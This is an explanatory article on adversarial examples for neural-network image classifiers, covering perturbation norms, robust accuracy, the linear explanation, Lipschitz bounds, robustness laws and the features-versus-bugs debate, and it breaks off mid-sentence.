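# Adversarial examples in neural networks: attack surfaces, the search for weak inputs, and defences

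## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, although the correct answer has not changed. The best-known case involves a photograph and a neural network, which is a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training data. The network labels the original photograph correctly. An attacker then shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network assigns the altered photograph to an unrelated class. Spam filters and malware detectors fail in much the same way, and the phenomenon is older than deep learning.

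Security is the obvious reason to study such inputs, since somebody may profit from the error, but they also bear on what networks learn. Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, object to the word "attack". They argue that people still recognise the altered picture, so a function that gives the right answer exists, and a network that fails has learned the task badly. They may well be right about the cause, but the attacker's point of view is still the useful one for measurement, because researchers who adopt it must state which changes count.

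### The classifier as a function

To a computer, a colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide them by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Three collections of labelled images recur in the research. MNIST has grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has colour images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, which a standard network takes at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

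A classifier is a function that takes such a list, x, and returns one score per class. In a neural network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The network's final scores are called logits, and Z(x, i) denotes the logit of class i. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1, by dividing each exp Z(x, i) by the sum of exp Z(x, j) over all classes j. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability.

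The loss is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct answer y. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, using the gradient, a list of slopes that shows how the loss changes with each weight. Backpropagation computes these slopes layer by layer, from the output backwards.

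The same calculation can run one step further, to the input. With the weights held fixed, it gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which consists of one slope for every number in the image. If the slope for some colour value is 2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. The estimate holds only for small changes, but an attacker wants small changes. One backward pass gives the direction that raises the loss for all 3,072 or 150,528 values at once.

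Two more ideas describe how near a network is to an error. Take two images that the network puts in different classes and blend one gradually into the other, as Trusov and colleagues suggest. Somewhere along the way the prediction switches. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs at which this happens, and ordinary training gives no guarantee about where it runs between the training images. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class:

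margin(x) = Z(x, y) − max Z(x, i), taken over all i ≠ y.

If the correct label, "cat", scores 7.1 and the next highest, "dog", scores 5.8, the margin is 1.3. The margin is positive when the answer is correct, negative when it is wrong, and zero when the input is on the boundary. Because the margin measures a difference in score rather than distance, an image with a large margin can still lie very close to the boundary if the scores change steeply around it.

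### The formal definition

Let δ be the perturbation, the list of changes the attacker adds to x, and let Δ be the set of perturbations the rules allow. In *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) call δ successful if it belongs to Δ and the highest-scoring class for x + δ is not y. For images, x + δ must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. This is the untargeted form, where any wrong class counts. In the targeted form, the attacker picks a class t other than y, and the highest-scoring class for x + δ must be t.

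Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, but the reverse isn't true. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the untargeted attack as a shortcut for trying every wrong class as the target and keeping the result closest to the original input. Attackers can also require an example to go further than just across the decision boundary, since another slight change might move it back. Carlini and Wagner's attack does this by requiring the target class's logit to exceed the highest other logit by a chosen amount, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

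The formula omits one condition from the verbal definition, that the correct answer stays the same. No formula can check this, so researchers choose Δ so small that every image in it should keep its label. Otherwise, redrawing a 3 as a 7 would count as fooling the network. An adversarial example should also resemble an original input. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner exclude hidden voice commands, which are sounds that a speech recogniser takes for speech but people do not. The limits are different for inputs other than images. A spammer, for example, can change much of an email as long as it still sells the product.

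The definition covers only changes to the input of a trained model. Tampering with the training data so that the model learns errors is called poisoning, and is a separate subject. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) use "evasion" for attacks that don't interfere with training. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute input gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access only to the model's outputs, or no access to the model.

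### How large a change is allowed

Researchers define "slightly" by measuring the size of a perturbation with a norm and setting a maximum, called the perturbation budget, ε. The table gives the four norms in common use for a toy perturbation of four values and for a perturbation that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255.

| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.05) | All 3,072 values moved by 8/255 |
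|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.2 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line length: square root of the sum of squares | 0.23 | 1.74 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the sizes of all changes | 0.35 | 96.4 |
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 3 | 3,072 |

Authors can differ in what they count for ℓ0. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel with all three colour values altered counts once.

The most familiar budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 200 on the 0-to-255 scale, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208, and may also change the values of every other pixel by up to 8. Each value changes by at most about 3% of its range. Values must stay on the scale, so a red of 3 can go down only to 0, though it can go up to 11.

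RobustBench's ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker change a single colour value by half its range or every value by about 2.3/255. The benchmark's ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet is 4/255, but some networks fail on much smaller changes. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, give wrong answers by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a step of 1 on the scale of 255.

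None of these norms measures how different two images look to people. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large perturbation under every one of them, though hardly anyone would notice. Croce and colleagues therefore treat resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Researchers still use these norms because they are easy to state and to compute with.

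### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every perturbation within the budget, including no perturbation at all. Robust accuracy is hard to measure because there are too many perturbations to try. With a budget of 8/255, each colour value has up to 17 permitted settings, so one CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

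So researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking the model and counting its errors. Suppose a model misclassifies 80 of 1,000 unmodified test images, and an attack finds adversarial examples for another 300. Those 380 failures are certain, because for each there is an image that the model gets wrong. The attack failed on the other 620, but a better one might succeed on some of them. The measured robust accuracy of 62% is therefore an upper bound, and a badly tuned attack can leave it far too high. Methods that prove inputs safe give a lower bound, but it is often much too low.

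The leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in 2021 classified 92.23% of unchanged images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 66.58% under the benchmark's standard set of attacks, and one additional attack lowered it to 66.56%. Robust models have since come closer to ordinary ones in accuracy on unchanged images, but *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds a substantial gap, especially on harder datasets.

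### From spam filters to deep networks

Biggio and Roli date the subject to 2004, with work on email, though many papers date it to 2014, when results on deep networks had just appeared. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied a naive Bayes spam filter. Such a filter weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights and compares the total with a threshold. The paper called the distance between the total and the threshold the "gap", an early relative of the margin. Its simulated spammer closed the gap by adding the most innocent-looking words first. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages in their original form and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words. A filter designed to anticipate this strategy missed only 93 of the altered messages, but its designers knew exactly how the spammer would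 behave.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), studied how much a spammer needs to know to get past a filter. Using Hotmail messages and two kinds of filter, they got half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer, without feedback from the filters. When the spammer could send test messages, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words, however, made a message look more like spam.

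These filters were linear, or nearly so. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) gave a general method for attacking any classifier with a differentiable score, including nonlinear ones. The method follows the gradient of the score with respect to the input, step by step, and pulls the input back whenever it goes beyond a maximum distance from the original. On MNIST, this turned a "3" into an image that the classifier labelled a "7", although it looked little like one.

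Their more serious test was on a detector that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. They allowed the attacker only to add keywords, because deleting content can corrupt a PDF. Five to ten additions were enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that thresholds a weighted sum. An attacker without access to the detector did almost as well by training a copy on 100 files. Neural networks seemed much harder to fool, but this was misleading. Their score was almost flat away from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. The search succeeded more often when Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew it towards known legitimate files, so a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

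Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought the problem to deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would make a network assign an image to a chosen class, and they found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. In their best-known figure, AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labels a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

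This was startling because the same networks did well on ordinary test images. A network that correctly classifies photographs it wasn't trained on should also correctly classify a near-copy of one it gets right, and it does when the changes are random. As with Lowd and Meek's dictionary words, the direction of a change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of two small neural networks to 0%, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. With noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable, 51% of answers were still correct.

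Such failures might still have been accidents of a particular training run. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half, trained separate networks on each half, and found that these networks shared some weaknesses. Perturbations made for a network trained on one half caused a 5.9% error rate in a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. This effect was modest, but when they enlarged the perturbations to a size of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

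They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples form tiny pockets, too rare to turn up in a test set but scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. They admitted that they did not deeply understand how often the pockets occur. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a much simpler explanation, that the networks themselves behave largely linearly.

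## How many small input changes add up to a wrong answer

The linear explanation is easiest to follow in a classifier with no hidden layers. Such a classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

It picks one class if this score is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the image. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker can treat each value separately, raising it by ε where the weight is positive and lowering it by ε where the weight is negative. This perturbation is ε·sign(w), and it raises the score by

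ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount. No other change within the budget moves the score further, because every term in the sum is already as large as it can be.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255. Changing one value by ε shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but if the attacker chooses the signs so that all the shifts go in the same direction, they add up to 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel and the typical total is about 0.017. The two perturbations have the same size in every norm, but the chosen signs have about 55 times the effect, and this ratio grows as the square root of the number of inputs. For an image with a score of 0.5, the chosen signs are more than enough to change the answer, while random signs would lower the score by even 0.1 only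 about once in 200 million tries.

Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation on this sum. An 8-bit image file cannot record differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to them, but a linear score can add thousands of tiny differences into a large one. They tested the idea on logistic regression, which passes a linear score through an S-shaped function to get a probability. The sign perturbation at ε = 0.25 raised their model's error rate on MNIST 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. That perturbation is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits. The pattern of signs has no obvious connection with the shape of a 3 or a 7.

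### From a linear score to a network

Deep networks are not linear, but they consist largely of linear parts. The most common non-linear function, the ReLU, passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit in a ReLU network switches between these two states, the logits are an exactly linear function of the input. Close to an image x, then, the margin m behaves like a linear score whose weights are the entries of its gradient, ∇m(x):

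m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ.

This is the first-order approximation. The attacker wants to lower the margin, so the best perturbation is −ε·sign(∇m(x)), and the estimated worst margin is

m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁.

Suppose a cat picture has a margin of 1.3 over "dog" and the absolute slopes add up to 60. At ε = 8/255 the estimated margin is 1.3 − 1.88 = −0.58, so the network probably answers "dog". The estimate reaches zero at ε = 1.3/60, or about 5.5/255, which is the estimated distance to the decision boundary. A class with a lower score than "dog" may have steeper slopes and therefore a closer boundary, so a careful calculation repeats this for every wrong class and keeps the smallest distance.

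How the attacker divides a perturbation δ of limited size among the inputs depends on the norm used to measure it. The dual norm of a gradient g, written ‖g‖*, is the largest value that g·δ can reach when δ has size 1 or less in that norm. The estimated distance to the boundary is therefore m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖* in any norm. The table shows this calculation for a margin of 0.7 and a gradient of (3, −4, 0).

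| Norm limiting δ | Dual norm of the gradient | Estimated distance | Perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.10 | (−0.10, 0.10, 0) |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.14 | (−0.084, 0.112, 0) |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: 4 | 0.175 | (0, 0.175, 0) |

With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker changes every input value that has a nonzero slope. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker changes each value in proportion to its slope, and with an ℓ1 budget, the attacker uses the whole budget on the value with the steepest slope.

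*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging classifiers by the steepness of their scores alone, because multiplying all the logits by ten makes the gradient ten times larger without changing any prediction. The margin also grows tenfold, so dividing one by the other cancels the effect of the scaling.

Experiments on a real network give some support to the approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST digit along the sign direction by varying ε, and the logits of their network traced nearly straight segments. Wrong answers filled long, unbroken stretches of the line, which is hard to reconcile with the tiny scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had imagined. The experiments used a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. When this network and a purely linear classifier both misclassified an altered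 digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Training the network on random noise did little to reduce its errors on adversarial examples, as the coin-toss sum would suggest. Its error rate on them was 89.4% after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with one kind of noise, and 90.4% with another.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods, some designed to resist attack. They compared the average size of each network's loss gradient with how often a multi-step attack changed its answers. The results fell almost on a single curve, whatever the training method. This is good evidence that gradient size explains much of the vulnerability, though the attack could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, about 1.3/255.

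### The steepest slope anywhere

The estimated distance uses the slope at x, and the slope may be steeper a short way off. A guarantee needs a limit on the slope everywhere. The Lipschitz constant of the margin is the smallest number L for which

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. For a differentiable function it equals the largest dual norm of the gradient at any input. No perturbation smaller than m(x)/L can change the answer, however the function curves.

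*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing L exactly is NP-hard, even for a two-layer ReLU network. A simple upper bound on L is the product of the spectral norms of all the layers' weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is its largest singular value, which is the most it can multiply the ℓ2 length of a change by, and a ReLU never lengthens a change.

The product is usually far too large because it assumes that the change one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies one value by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite, each layer can stretch a change tenfold. The bound is therefore 100, but the two layers together leave every change the same size. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gets smaller bounds by multiplying matrices together before taking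 norms, which lets such effects cancel. The product also ignores the units that a ReLU has switched off, since it is equally valid for any activation function with slopes between −1 and 1.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that for ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude above the steepest slope they measured at 200,000 images. The true maximum slope is probably near the lower figure, at least around real data. In a two-dimensional toy problem, where they could sample a million points, the steepest slope was 144, compared with 136 at the training points alone and 389 for the product. They had no upper bound for a vision transformer, because attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the input, so the slope can grow without limit.

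As a network gets deeper, the product grows much faster than the network's steepness, L. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) proved in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* that in very wide networks with random weights and no bias terms, L grows with depth only as the square root of a logarithm. Going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies that factor by about 2.4, while the product grows exponentially with depth.

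### Larger images

Goodfellow and colleagues described ε‖w‖₁ as growing in proportion to the number of inputs, which holds if the typical weight stays the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that weights normally shrink as inputs are added. Standard practice before training is to draw each weight at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit, which keeps signals from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through the layers. With d inputs, a typical weight is then proportional to 1/√d, so ‖w‖₁ grows as √d.

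Doubling the width and height of the CIFAR-10 image in the worked sum gives 12,288 values and weights of ±0.005. The coin-toss shift is still 0.017, but the worst shift doubles to 1.93. The usual way of setting initial weights lets the effect of chosen changes grow with the size of the input, even though it keeps the effect of random changes steady. Starting with much smaller weights wouldn't solve this, because the signal would fade as it passed through a deep network.

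Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √d growth for ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. The proof assumes independent weights across layers, uncorrelated weights within a unit, and ReLUs that switch off half of their inputs regardless of the weights. These conditions hold well at the start of training but not afterwards. The theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it. Dirksen and colleagues find growth proportional to d for the ℓ∞ case, because the input weights in their set-up do not shrink as the image grows.

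To test whether the pattern persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 by 256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it, although accuracy on unchanged images stayed the same. Training on adversarial examples weakened the effect and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. The budget in these tests was only 0.08% of the pixel range, or about 0.2/255, so they provide little evidence about attacks at 8/255.

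### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network could also be steep because it is too small to be anything else. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit of this kind. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy training examples, each with d input values, more closely than the noise should allow. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

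√(nd/p).

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. By the classical rule of thumb, about 60,000 parameters are enough to fit them, but the law gives a Lipschitz constant of about 28 at that size. Reducing it to about 1 takes roughly nd = 60,000 × 784 ≈ 47 million parameters.

The proof starts from one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. The theorem assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function of a random input is almost always close to its average. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. The fixed function is therefore nearly constant, and its chance of matching n labels drawn at random from −1 and 1 is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For one of them to have a realistic chance of fitting the labels, p must be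 at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

Besides isoperimetry, the law requires that the labels contain real noise and that the weights are not astronomically large. It uses the ℓ2 norm for slopes and squared error for fit. It is also only a lower bound, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth model with nd parameters, although Bubeck and Sellke construct one. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, cites earlier work on random features models, which stay sensitive however many parameters they have.

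The result depends heavily on the assumption about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that for general data about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. Peter replaces isoperimetry with a looser condition that allows more extreme values. The original rate still holds when there are no more parameters than examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors, but the guaranteed steepness falls for much larger models. Under this condition, a smooth fit requires only about n√d parameters, or 1.7 million for MNIST.

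*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer ReLU networks with no limit on their weights. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can break the law. For classifiers, von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance to the decision boundary. Under isoperimetry, they again find that a close fit with a large average distance requires about nd parameters.

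Bubeck and Sellke also tried the law on real data, in a comparison they call highly speculative. They guessed that MNIST images vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, so the law would require one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments, networks had become robust on MNIST at somewhere between 200,000 and three million. For ImageNet they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the robust networks of the time had 100 million to a billion. But those experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images under ℓ∞ limits, whereas the law concerns training error and ℓ2 slopes. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) begins to connect the two, but its main bound for arbitrary data is of order n^(1/d), which is 1.01 for MNIST and so rules out almost nothing.

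### Where the linear picture fails

The first problem is curvature. As the perturbation grows, ReLUs switch on and off and the gradient changes, so the signs that were best at x may be wrong halfway to the edge of the budget. The fast gradient sign method takes the whole step at once, so it underestimates how vulnerable a network is. Stronger attacks recompute the gradient as they go. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tracked how much the gradient's direction changed from step to step in small networks trained on pictures of clothing. Networks trained on adversarial examples showed similar patterns even when their robust accuracies differed substantially. The linear estimate is usable when the gradient is steady, but the decision boundary may still be close to x.

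Saturated units cause the opposite error. An S-shaped unit's curve is almost flat at large inputs. At an input of 8, its output is 0.9997 and its slope is about 0.0003, so a straight-line estimate puts the point where the output falls to 0.5 nearly 1,500 units away, when it is actually 8 units away. The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 looked safe for this reason. The softmax also flattens out when one class has a probability near 1, which is one reason to compute the margin from logits rather than probabilities.

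A large perturbation budget can also push pixel values outside the valid range. A pixel that is already black can't be made darker, so if the sign perturbation would darken it, its contribution to ε‖∇m(x)‖₁ is lost. Most MNIST pixels are fully black, so the formula can considerably overstate the change in m(x) there, even if the network is perfectly linear.

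## Where the sensitivity comes from

The linear picture explains how thousands of small changes can add up, but not why ordinary training produces weights that respond to patterns that look meaningless, or why separately trained networks share weaknesses. Researchers disagree about whether the cause lies in the data, in how networks store what they learn, or in the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

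### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks respond to these patterns because the patterns really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for every image:

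E[ min y·f(x + δ), taken over all δ in Δ ] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small adversarial change to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only predictive accuracy, so it doesn't favour a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

In a simple case, each class is a Gaussian cloud with independent inputs, and the best classifier weights each input by its class mean divided by its variance. If one input has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the classifier gives the second 40 times as much weight. Used alone, the first gives the right answer 84% of the time and the second 98%. Shifting the second input by 0.2 turns typical evidence for one class into equally strong evidence for the other, but the same shift barely changes the evidence from the first.

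"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports its best experiment on images that look mislabelled to a person, such as a dog labelled "cat". It gave each CIFAR-10 training image a new label and perturbed the image, by at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, so that an ordinary network would predict that label. It then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered ones with their true labels. With randomly chosen new labels, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that helps to classify unaltered images.

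The features the network learned from were not necessarily fragile. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear model on the same kind of data using only features he could prove were robust, and it classified 23.5% of clean images correctly. The perturbations had evidently strengthened some robust features too. Ilyas and colleagues also made a second version of the data that avoids this problem and is much better evidence for fragile features. Every image of a given class gets the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer. A network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of clean images correctly, while Goh's linear model got only 6.8% right, which is worse than guessing.

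### Examples that are only bugs

Not every adversarial example works this way. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that fools one network while ten others still classify the image correctly. It lowers the sum of the first network's loss on the wrong label and the other ten's average loss on the right one. With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, but its examples fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for examples from an ordinary multi-step gradient attack. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with his examples, the new network got 2.5% of clean images right, because it had learned to attach the wrong labels to what the pictures visibly showed.

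He also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule resists perturbations of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on 10,000 of these images until it fitted even the wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the weakness came from overfitting.

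Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause. They also thought Nakkiran's result gave some support to their explanation of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. If networks trained on similar data pick up the same fragile features, an attack on those features should work on all of them. They had already tested this by training five network designs on mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they did not transfer and networks learned nothing from them.

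In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to count the two kinds. For each network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting weights. They measured how far a perturbation moved the copies' average prediction, as a fraction of the usual difference between real images of the two classes. If the fraction is near zero, the example exploits a quirk of one network, which they call a bug. The table shows how often the fraction was below 0.1 among successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks.

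| Budget (ℓ∞) | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Bugs account for most successful attacks at the smallest budget, but at 8/255 nearly every attack on an ordinary network also affects the copies. Sharpness-aware training, which keeps the loss low even when the weights shift slightly, removed many of the bugs but did not make the fragile features more robust. The average perturbation needed to alter those features was 0.013 per value with or without it, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

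The method uses transfer to decide which examples exploit features, so it can't also show that features cause transfer. But in a separate check, Crawford and colleagues made small changes to the images by flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring them. This restored the correct answer for about 86% of examples built not to transfer, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label. The team thinks the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

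Their replication also exposes a weakness in blaming the data alone. Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that a robust network uses, and ordinary training on these images gave a fairly robust network. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this at a budget of 3/255, where robust accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. At 8/255, the network trained on the rebuilt images reached only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 exploited features rather than bugs. The network had apparently found new fragile features in data meant to exclude them, so what counts as a feature depends partly on how the network processes the image.

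### Do the same patterns affect people?

If perturbations contain real information about a class, people might respond to it too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) began by flashing images to 38 people, with pixel values changed by up to 32 out of 255. Participants made more errors on these images than on images with the same perturbation flipped upside down (95% confidence interval for the difference: 4 to 9 percentage points). However, such large changes might simply have hidden important details.

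In three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants looked at two altered versions of one picture for as long as they liked and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. The changes were between 2 and 16 on the scale of 255. On average, people chose the version that networks also scored as more cat-like about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. One experiment compared perturbations towards two different wrong classes, so participants were not just picking the less damaged picture.

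A slight bias in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than mistaking an elephant for a clock. An earlier critique, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler changes and stricter comparisons than the earlier work they describe, so their small effect is probably real. It suggests that some adversarial perturbations contain patterns from natural images, rather than only exploiting a defect specific to one network.

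### Features that share space

A layer with 512 units describes each image by 512 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. If the network represents each feature as a direction in that space, at most 512 of these directions can be at right angles to one another. Networks can represent more than 512 features by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap usually does little harm because most features are absent from any one image.

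The cost appears when the network reads a feature back. Let a_i be the strength of feature i and v_i its direction, with length 1. The layer's activation is h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and the reading for feature j is

v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i), summed over all i ≠ j.

Interference is the sum of the small contributions that other active features make to a feature's reading. Suppose 200 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05. An ordinary photograph in which five of them are active at strength 1 adds at most 0.25 to the reading for "dog". An attacker who raises all 200 by 0.1 adds 1.0. The linear explanation uses the same kind of sum, but over pixels instead of internal features. Interference would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since they activate many features unrelated to dogs.

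Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea, which Elhage and colleagues had proposed in 2022. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when the features are rarer in the data. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition generally had larger reconstruction errors under attack. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so their arrangement matters as well as their number. Adversarial training reduced superposition and roughly halved the average interference.

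Gorton and Lewis could not control or directly measure superposition in a full-sized ResNet18, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust networks more accurately, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer directions may be easier to rebuild however much the network's features overlap. They also found that a multi-step attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. This fits the theory, although a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

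### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which they could calculate the right answer after any perturbation. Each input has a block of numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. The network multiplies the input by a matrix W, which squeezes it into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and then reads class c along a direction w_c. To move an input from class s to class t within an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation is proportional to

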